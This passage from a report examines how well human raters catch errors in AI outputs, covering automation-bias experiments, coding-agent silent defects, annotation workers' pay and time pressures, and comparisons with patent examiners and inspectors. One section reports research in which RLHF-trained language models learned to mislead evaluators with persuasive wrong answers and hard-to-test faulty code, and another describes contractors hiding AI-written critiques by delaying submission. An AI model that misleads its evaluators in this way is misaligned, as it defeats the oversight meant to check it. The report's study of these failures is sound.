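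The gap between types of error is much larger than any of these differences. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelled or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules about what counts as a valid value, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Pay and deadlines can't explain this gap, since the same people worked under the same terms on all the tables. Anyone can find a mismatched digit by comparing two numbers, but people have to understand a rule to apply it.

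### When an AI has already given a verdict

An automated assessment can shape reviewers' judgement even when they take their time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave 410 crowdworkers excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines, and asked them to label the themes. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from a language model, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

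Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's labels. When workers could see GPT-4's labels, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the form presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers endorsed rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The workers were not rushing. On the main set of excerpts, the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, while those who worked alone took 54, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted workers failed simple comprehension questions no more often than those who worked alone, and they reported more confidence in their answers.

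These themes are matters of interpretation, so the change in labels doesn't prove that the workers made more mistakes. A suggestion may have pointed out something they would have overlooked. But the changed labels are a poor test of the model that supplied the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its own answers were the same. A system that selects AI judges by their agreement with human labels, as Project Kaleidoscope does, would overrate a judge in the same way if the human raters had seen its verdicts first. Checking whether the raters agreed with each other wouldn't reveal the problem, because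 they would all have seen the same verdicts.

When a task has a right answer, wrong AI suggestions cause errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When an AI's label was wrong, crowdworkers also gave a wrong answer 76% of the time and tutors 66% of the time, so expertise gave only some protection. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions.

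In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job, in which people check scores that an AI judge has already assigned. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants to verify the AI's work and not to copy it, but didn't mention the planted errors.

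The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, and objected to 10% of the AI's sound scores. A catch meant rating agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5, so a doubtful 3 counted as a miss. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. This doesn't support the idea that reviewers tend to let generous scores pass, but only nine of the planted scores were too high, and the difference could easily be chance.

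The experts seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where the AI was right. About one in six of the revisions prompted by planted errors moved towards the error, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. When an expert changed nothing, their own independent score stood, so the AI's error was not approved. On a platform where the AI's score takes effect unless the reviewer overrides it, the same reluctance to make changes would leave the error in place.

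The AI judge also helped. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of this improvement may have come from judging the videos a second time, since no group did so without the AI, and the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. But the AI was clearly useful for one video about cell division, which placed DNA replication at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct before the AI flagged it.

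### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what reviewers did before reaching their verdicts. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and code with a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements, in two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it over.

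In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance other than the correct zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The researchers traced where each attempt ended.

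| What the participant did | Silent defects | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 | 0 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | 0 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 | 0 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | 0 |
| Recognised the defect through a targeted check | 30 | 26 |
| Found the defect in another way | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 28 |

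Nearly everyone did something beyond the minimum, so activity is a poor guide to the quality of a review. Confidence was no better. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that audited only the approvals its reviewers felt unsure about would have missed most of these cases. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed.

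Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success rates varied even more between tasks, from 8% to 75%.

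Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They still went beyond the required tests on about 92% of tasks, so the gain came from better-aimed checks and a better reading of the results. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

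Suspicion may not last, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after code that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the contrast as suggestive. In the emissions experiment, starting with three wrong figures had no effect on how people judged the later ones. A failed test is obvious, but a participant who overlooked the early errors in the emissions tables would have learned nothing from them.

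### Answers trained to win approval

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the errors or a model happened to make them. Training on human approval could teach a model to produce errors that people tend to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared people's verdicts on each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against predicted human ratings.

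In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the help of the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but afterward people approved wrong answers much more often.

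| Task and source of the training signal | False-approval rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the original model's. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the evaluators' tests, whereas the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test.

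All evaluators on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much the limit contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. Even before the training, people approved more than 40% of the wrong answers. They could search the passage for support, but they would often have had time to examine only a convincing argument with a well-chosen quotation.

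The result became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major flaws in the training code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

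The critics reran one of the three settings, the reading task with general preferences. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. When they switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes, the pattern disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then restored the missing text problem but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return, so the choice of model seems to have mattered too. According to the critics, the original researchers said they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't check a long source either.

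Chandna and colleagues' critique undermines the claim that normal training produces a model that has learned to argue persuasively without knowing the facts. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and their objections don't affect the finding that people with three or ten minutes approved many wrong answers, and more of them when the model had learned to argue this way. A developer whose raters cannot check the source may create similar conditions by accident, but the size of the effect in these experiments doesn't show how often that happens.

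### Unseen, unsought and knowingly passed defects

The experiments offer very different amounts of evidence on defects that reviewers looked at without recognising, never looked for, or recognised and approved anyway.

The best-documented explanation is that reviewers do not notice the defects. The 12 experts who accepted the mistake about DNA replication had watched the video, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge the point. Evaluators of the retrained coding model worked slightly harder than before but missed more defects. In the emissions experiment, participants caught most of the errors that required only comparing numbers but few of the figures that broke the counting rules, which fits the same explanation.

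Unsought defects are harder to count because it isn't clear how much effort qualifies as looking. Of the 43 silent defects that programmers left in place, six remained after only the required tests, and another 23 after general checks that were unlikely to reveal them. About two-thirds of the misses were unsought if those general checks were perfunctory, but only 14% were if the checks were the best the participants knew how to do. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users before the experiment, and their answers suggest that both happen. Some admitted choosing not to check work that seemed unimportant, and others realised only afterwards that they had not checked properly. The three-minute limit on the reading task created a third possibility, that people wanted to look but ran out of time.

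There is almost no evidence that reviewers knowingly passed defects. Four programmers' tasks ended with a defect that the participant had recognised but not successfully fixed, and they may have believed that their repair had worked. The closest thing to such evidence is that people objected less often when they had to type in a corrected figure. Some may have spotted an error and clicked "correct" to avoid the extra work, but others may have stopped looking for errors because finding them would only make more work, and some may have been unsure and given the AI the benefit of the doubt. Comparing how often the two groups caught misspelled numbers would help separate these explanations, because most people who looked at the table noticed those.

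The experiments were also poorly suited to getting reviewers to approve work they knew was flawed. When researchers tied pay to verdicts, they rewarded correct ones, and nobody earned more by approving. No participant had a client waiting for the batch or a supervisor who would question a rejection.

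## Accounts from people who do the grading

Commercial raters work under pressures that the experiments left out, such as time targets, pay that stops when a timer runs out, and the risk that the client will take its business elsewhere. Most public evidence about these pressures comes from the workers, who often speak anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. A few companies that hire them have also described their rules.

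### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 people in the US who train and test AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

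Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. If all 160 people answered the question, that is at least 56 workers, or just over a third of the sample. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping prevents a hasty score from that rater, but the next person may face the same limit.

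A time estimate can be correct on average and still be too short for many tasks. If one answer takes two minutes to check and another takes eight, the average is five minutes. A vendor that pays for time worked, up to five minutes per task, will pay for only seven of those ten minutes. A Telus worker described a similar cap, with five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, and said anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five.

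In the report's summary, 87% of workers have employers who regularly assign them tasks without adequate training, but that figure includes everyone who did not answer "never". In the detailed results, 20% said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. Only 46%, then, faced the problem at least several times a week. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidance that didn't cover the range of AI responses they saw each day. A rater in that position could miss defects even with unlimited time.

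AWU-CWA and TechEquity piloted the survey with union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with grievances had more reason to respond, and both organisations campaign for better conditions, but some of the worst-treated workers may have stayed away for fear of retaliation. The percentages therefore describe the 160 respondents and may not hold for all US data workers. Some respondents also had jobs other than rating, such as writing content. Who took part matters less for the interviews, because one accurate account is enough to show that a vendor used a particular rule, though not how many vendors use it.

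### How pay rules change the cost of checking

The cost of another minute of a rater's time depends on the contract, but the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile valued every minute at 50 cents.

Mercor advises clients to pay annotators by the hour, at least at the start of a project. It warns that pay per task encourages them to take shortcuts, rush through instructions and do the minimum needed to avoid discipline. Pay per task also gives them a reason to choose short, easy tasks. Mercor acknowledges that hourly pay gives annotators no incentive to be efficient, and says clients could cap the paid time per task or add a bonus for each one. But it notes that caps discourage people from taking complex tasks and that bonuses can encourage rushing. Mercor takes a percentage of what its contractors earn, so it isn't a neutral adviser on pay, and it offers no data for the comparison.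 Still, its concerns about speed match what workers at other companies describe.

Some projects use both hourly and per-task pay. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), seven internal annotators earned an hourly wage, while an outside company's annotators earned a fee for each accepted conversation. Low-quality conversations could be rejected or sent back to be redone. Both groups earned well above the minimum wage, so per-task pay isn't necessarily low.

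Other contracts change the rate partway through a task. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former worker at a large annotation company described earning $25 an hour for a set number of minutes, then about $14 an hour until the task timed out. Anyone who hadn't submitted by then received nothing. A former Outlier worker described the same penalty to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, on tasks with a one-hour limit.

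The same check costs a rater very different amounts under these rules. Suppose a rater earning $25 an hour has more tasks waiting but wants another ten minutes to read the article behind the factory summary.

| Pay rule | Earnings lost by taking ten more minutes |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay with no cap | $0 |
| Hourly pay that falls to $14 after a set time, already reached | $1.83 |
| Fixed pay per task, or hourly pay with a cap already reached | $4.17 |
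| No pay if the task expires, with an hour already worked | $29.17 |

The last figure includes $25 for the hour already worked. A timer like this puts little pressure on someone well within the limit, but makes it very expensive to open one more source near the end.

A shortage of work can reverse the incentive. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they received pay when none were available. An hourly rater with nothing else in the queue earns more by using all the paid time allowed than by finishing early. That rater might check thoroughly or leave the page open.

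The way time is tracked matters too. In Glassdoor's *Pitiful pay and lack of tasks* (2025), an anonymous Outlier worker complained that tasks required checking answers against other websites, but that the time spent on those sites, around half of the work by the worker's estimate, didn't count. If this is accurate, a rater would lose pay by looking up a fact instead of guessing a score. One unverified review is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the time went uncounted because of a rule or a software fault.

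Speed can also determine whether a rater keeps the job. The Spinoff's author learned from a team leader that the company was happy with the quality of the work but not its speed, and never found out what speed was expected. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) described software that calculated performance from time spent and reassigned a task if the worker ran over time. His tasks included reviewing AI output, and he called the time limits "a crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy.

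Other workers were also unsure how companies judged them. Only 14% of those surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, refers to each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A rater who doesn't know the target can't tell how much time they can safely spend checking, and may hurry more than the company intended.

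Clients can put vendors under similar pressure. A worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet secured the project. Faster work would help the vendor win the contract, but the client would suffer much of the harm from any bad ratings.

Credentialed experts can earn far more than the survey's median. Mercor puts its average contracted rate at $90 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists rates advertised on 4 December 2026 for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, ranging from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. High pay gives experts more to lose if a client dismisses them for careless work. It also makes unpaid checking more expensive, since someone who could be earning $300 an hour gives up $50 by spending ten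 minutes on it.

Expert grading doesn't have to be rushed. Mercor's job posting *Business Domain Expert* offered 25 specialists $60 to $80 an hour to complete a professional task themselves and then rank five AI attempts at it. These raters would have worked through the source files before they saw a model's answer, so they would be less likely to approve it without reading it, although they could still rush the comparison.

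### Contractors who review other contractors

OpenAI's contractors have to both score and critique ChatGPT's replies. According to one guide that Cox quotes, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". If contractors have to critique good replies as well as bad ones, giving a high score saves them less effort than it would on a form that requires reasons only for low scores.

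But a contractor can get an AI to write the critique. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that a second group of contractors reviews the first group's work for signs of this. These include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI writing and very fast completion. Internal instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable, or use AI to write their own feedback.

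Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said that companies had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Neither Mercor nor the contractors said how many people had been dismissed, though one contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

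This enforcement makes it risky to work very fast, which offsets some of the pressure to hurry. However, a contractor can generate a critique in seconds and wait a few minutes before submitting it, so the recorded time would look normal even though nobody had read the reply.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote an interview that Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater who worked on Google's AI models, gave to More Perfect Union. He said that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of doing independent research. He thought the aim was to collect as many ratings as possible. Asking Gemini could raise scores, because if Gemini wrote the answer that a rater was checking, it might repeat the same mistake, and the rater would take the repetition as confirmation.

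A change in Google's policy could have a similar effect. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, citing TechCrunch, report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can judge the tone of a medical answer but not the dose can't deduct points for a wrong dose, so the answer will tend to score too high unless the rater marks it down for being hard to follow. Google may still learn something useful about tone from such ratings, provided it doesn't treat them as evidence of medical accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment when The Nation (2025) reported on its raters' conditions.

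### Careless and hostile ratings

Not all shortcuts raise scores. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training.

Random verdicts can make a batch look worse than it is while still letting defects through. If a reviewer flipped a coin for each of the 100 outputs in the earlier example, they would approve about 50, although 80 were sound. They would return about 40 sound outputs and approve about 10 of the 20 defective ones. A client looking only at the pass rate would think this reviewer was strict.

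Some raters compare outputs instead of approving or rejecting them, so they can't over-score them all. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through Telus, compares the results of two versions of a search algorithm side by side. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer the better version. If a quarter of all raters chose at random, its share would fall to 72.5%. If that quarter reversed their preferences, as the saboteur described doing, it would fall to 65%. Either way, the better version's lead would look smaller, even though nobody had over-scored both versions.

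Data from academic projects suggests that poor-quality ratings are common when researchers recruit large numbers of people. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), people evaluated AI responses to tasks from their occupations. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons including repetitive ratings, minimal time on the survey pages and contradictory answers. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people from the Global South compared pairs of texts for an average of $15 an hour, and the researchers excluded 46.8% of the ratings. One filter caught ratings made in less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time, or about ten seconds for 1,000 characters.

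These exclusion rates also depend on how strict the researchers' filters were, and commercial raters may behave differently from survey participants. The reasons for exclusion don't show that the discarded ratings were too generous, since someone who gives every response the same score could just as easily choose a 4 as a 7.

The former Outlier worker described a project that paid nothing unless the worker made the AI fail within two hours, which would give someone near the deadline a financial reason to call a borderline answer a failure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also quote a former Outlier worker, possibly a different one, who said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their answer on a business topic. When workers wanted to appeal, managers often told them to raise their average by doing more good work. If appeals have no effect, a reviewer can reject work without spending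 time defending the decision. OpenAI's reviewers also don't have to defend their suspicions of AI use, because their instructions tell them not to explain why. The stated reason is that people could hide AI use more easily if they knew what reviewers look for, but withholding the explanation also makes a wrongful accusation harder to contest.

The accounts probably contain more complaints about harsh reviewers than lenient ones because workers can lose pay when their work is unfairly rejected, which gives them a good reason to tell a journalist or a union. A worker whose mediocre work is wrongly approved loses nothing and may never know about the mistake. The lack of complaints about lenient reviewers is therefore little evidence that leniency is rare.

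Stress or exhaustion from working conditions might also affect judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this is plausible because large annotation projects have often exposed workers to sustained psychological strain. Much of that evidence comes from content moderation, where people look at disturbing material all day. The paper leaves open how often people who rank AI responses work under similar conditions, and whether the strain changes their ratings. A tired rater might approve whatever is on screen, but might also lose patience with a long answer and mark it down.

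## What deadlines do to approval in other professions

Researchers have used years of records from patent offices and health departments to measure whether people approve more when hurried or tired. The clearest evidence comes from US patent examiners, because their employer cuts their time for each decision on a known schedule.

### Patent examiners with less time

An examiner at the US Patent Office searches earlier patents and publications for evidence that an invention isn't new or is an obvious step from what people already knew. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant it unless they can give a reason to refuse it. The examiner needs almost no justification to grant a patent. Rejecting an application takes more of the examiner's time, because they must write out the reasons and the applicant can then argue, amend the application or start the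 process again.

The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the number of hours it expects an examiner to spend on each application, and cuts it by 10 to 15% each time the examiner is promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts to test whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time.

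Senior examiners also have more experience than junior ones and have chosen to stay in the job. Frakes and Wasserman therefore tracked the same examiners over time, using nearly 1.2 million applications decided by about 9,000 people. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better inventions. Examiners also spend different lengths of time in each grade, so the researchers could separate the effect of a promotion from that of another year's experience.

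The table shows how an examiner's hours and grant rate change as the examiner moves up the federal pay scale. The hours are for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the increases in grant rate are averages across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
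| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so even the adjusted increase is large. The adjustment treats examiners in the same two-year band of experience as equivalent, such as those with two and three years in the job. Frakes and Wasserman needed an assumption like this because every examiner gains a year of experience each calendar year, so the data can't fully separate the effects of experience and calendar year.

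The pattern between promotions supports their explanation. Grant rates jumped when examiners moved up a grade, then eventually fell while they stayed in it. After more than eight years at GS-14, examiners granted patents at a rate over five percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Examiners also receive pay rises within a grade, with no cut in hours. If experience or higher pay made them lenient, their grant rates should have kept rising between promotions. An earlier study by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners granted more patents, but it had no data on promotions.

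Examiners also cut back on obviousness rejections, the most time-consuming kind. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier sources, whereas a single source can show that it isn't new. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by five percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection. Other kinds of rejection levelled out but did not decline. The comparable defects in AI outputs are those a rater can find only by consulting several sources. For example, a hurried rater might still catch a badly written summary but miss one that contradicts the article.

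Less supervision could also explain some of the increase. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners gain authority to sign off on some or all of their decisions alone, which would lower the chance of an audit used in the earlier incentive calculation. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't formally change how much review examiners received. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their review at those promotions. They doubt that this explains the results, partly because obviousness rejections fell the most, but an examiner who expected less review might also drop the most laborious work first. The decline in grant rates between promotions is better evidence against this explanation, since supervisors would have had to relax at each promotion and then gradually become stricter again.

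The researchers tested whether the extra patents were weak by looking at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

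A seven-point drop in the average implies that the additional patents were much worse than the rest. For example, an examiner grants 60 of 100 applications, and 48% of those patents, or about 29, also succeed abroad. With less time, the same examiner grants 70, and 41% succeed abroad, which is still about 29. The ten extra grants therefore add almost no patents that the foreign offices would accept. The true drop could plausibly be as small as three points, and then two or three of the ten would succeed. The example also assumes that grant rates rose as much for inventions with foreign applications as for the rest.

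Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every patent examiner as much time as those at pay grade GS-7 would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. With a fixed budget, longer reviews would lengthen the queue. They calculate that the savings from fewer lawsuits would more than cover the added salaries.

Raters face the same pressure wherever they have to explain objections but not approvals. But patent examiners have hours for each case rather than minutes, and they can spend longer on one case and less on another, which raters with a time limit on each task can't do. The size of the effect on patents is therefore a poor guide to how many more defective AI outputs a rater would approve with half the time.

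### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Organisations can also face deadlines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the FDA has committed to target dates for acting on their applications. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that the drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems, including withdrawals from the market and new warnings of serious risks.

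FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the association did not persist after correction. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but maintained that drugs approved close to a deadline still had more problems. Safety withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result considerably.

Even with perfect data, the comparison would be hard to interpret. The FDA may approve straightforward drugs early and leave more difficult ones until close to the deadline. Those drugs might have had more problems however long the review took. The outcome measure also covers only drugs that reached the market, so it would miss any sound drugs that officials rejected because of the deadline.

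The FDA can meet a target date by turning an application down, so a deadline doesn't in itself favour approval. Similarly, an AI company's launch date gives a reviewer little reason to approve a batch if returning it wouldn't delay the launch. The reviewer comes under pressure to approve when a rejection would mean missing the date.

### Inspectors at the end of the day

Restaurant inspectors, like patent examiners, have to do extra work to object. An inspector who suspects a freezer is too warm must measure the temperature, recall the rule and document the violation, and may then have to argue with the owner. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, tested whether inspectors do less of this as the day goes on. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, using 12,017 inspections from Alaska, a county in Illinois and a county in New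 Jersey.

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), an earlier draft of the paper, estimated that each additional inspection in a day led to 3.15% fewer recorded violations, or about 9% fewer by the fourth inspection than in the first. With an average of 2.4 violations recorded per inspection, that would mean roughly one unrecorded violation for every five fourth inspections. When an inspection was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time, inspectors recorded a further 5% fewer violations. The published version measures fatigue by the time already spent inspecting that day instead of the number of visits, and reaches the same conclusion.

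Inspectors didn't appear to be leaving the cleanest kitchens until last. Kitchens whose inspections were at risk of running late had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others. Ibanez and Toffel also controlled for the time of day, in case kitchens became cleaner between breakfast and dinner.

These effects are smaller than the published paper's headline figure might suggest. The paper estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the daily schedule had no effect and a separate effect, from the previous inspection's results, doubled. The draft estimates that eliminating the effect of earlier inspections would raise recorded violations by 3.1%, and eliminating the end-of-shift effect by 1.4%.

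Fatigue lowers the number of violations inspectors record, but a worse result at the previous establishment raises it. If that establishment had at least two more violations than at its own prior inspection, inspectors recorded about 8% more at the next one. An improvement had no detectable effect. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues may have reacted similarly, since they caught more silent defects immediately after code that had visibly failed. A rater's score may therefore depend partly on the quality of the preceding outputs as well as their number.

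Inspectors also cited 11% fewer violations when they returned to an establishment they had inspected before, even after adjustment for the general tendency of establishments to improve with each inspection. They may have become more lenient with people they knew, but the staff may also have learned what that inspector looked for.

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that fewer citations mean more missed violations. Ibanez and Toffel assumed that inspectors never cite a violation that isn't there, because a citation requires evidence, and their interviews with inspectors supported this. The assumption is less safe for reviews of AI outputs. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to some sound scores, so a tired rater who objected less often might also make fewer false rejections.

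A rater can become mentally tired over a long session, but doesn't have to drive between restaurants or search a walk-in freezer as an inspector does. Many raters can stop between tasks, whereas an inspector who leaves halfway through an inspection has to travel back the next day. The end-of-shift effect may apply more closely to tasks with an expiry time, since raters can't stop halfway through those without losing pay. A rater may face a written appeal, but seldom an argument in person like the one an inspector can have with a restaurant owner.

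### Managers whose ratings have consequences

Some people rate generously even when they have enough time. A manager who gives an employee a low rating may have to defend it in a difficult conversation, deny the employee a pay rise and then keep working with them. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies that compared ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions with ratings for research or employee development.

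Ratings with consequences were a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, or about a third after correcting for the ratings' unreliability. If scores are normally distributed, the uncorrected difference would move an employee from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, it would add 0.3 points to the average score.

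Three studies supplied 92% of the roughly 58,000 ratings, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. The results varied widely, partly depending on who was rating whom, and in a few studies the ratings with consequences were lower. The figures below are in standard deviations, corrected for unreliability.

| Setting | How much higher ratings with consequences were |
|---|---|
| Real organisations | 0.41 |
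| Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Managers or other staff as raters | 0.50 |
| Students as raters | 0.22 |
| Rating someone below them | 0.40 |
| Rating someone above them | 0.09 |
| Rating people observed directly | 0.41 |
| Rating people from written descriptions | 0.15 |
| Rating people on video | −0.04 |

Grading an AI's answer is most like rating a written description, because no employee will lose a pay rise or complain to a colleague over a low score. The effect was small for written descriptions, but only four of the studies used them, and the difference from direct observation could have been due to chance.

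Reviewers who check other raters' grading are closer to the manager's position, because a rejection can cost the rater money. They should therefore be more likely to grade leniently to avoid conflict than reviewers who score a model's answers. This leniency should be weaker if the reviewer is anonymous and never has to explain a decision. In online labour markets, for instance, employers have given franker feedback in private than in public.

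A vendor that reports poor work risks annoying the client it depends on, much as pollution auditors may hesitate to report violations by the factory that pays them.

In the experiments on people checking AI work, objecting had few consequences. If ratings differ between laboratories and real organisations as they do in job appraisals, these experiments will have underestimated how generously people rate when an objection could harm a colleague or lose the reviewer a client. They would still give a fair estimate of how often people fail to notice defects.

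### When rejecting is easier

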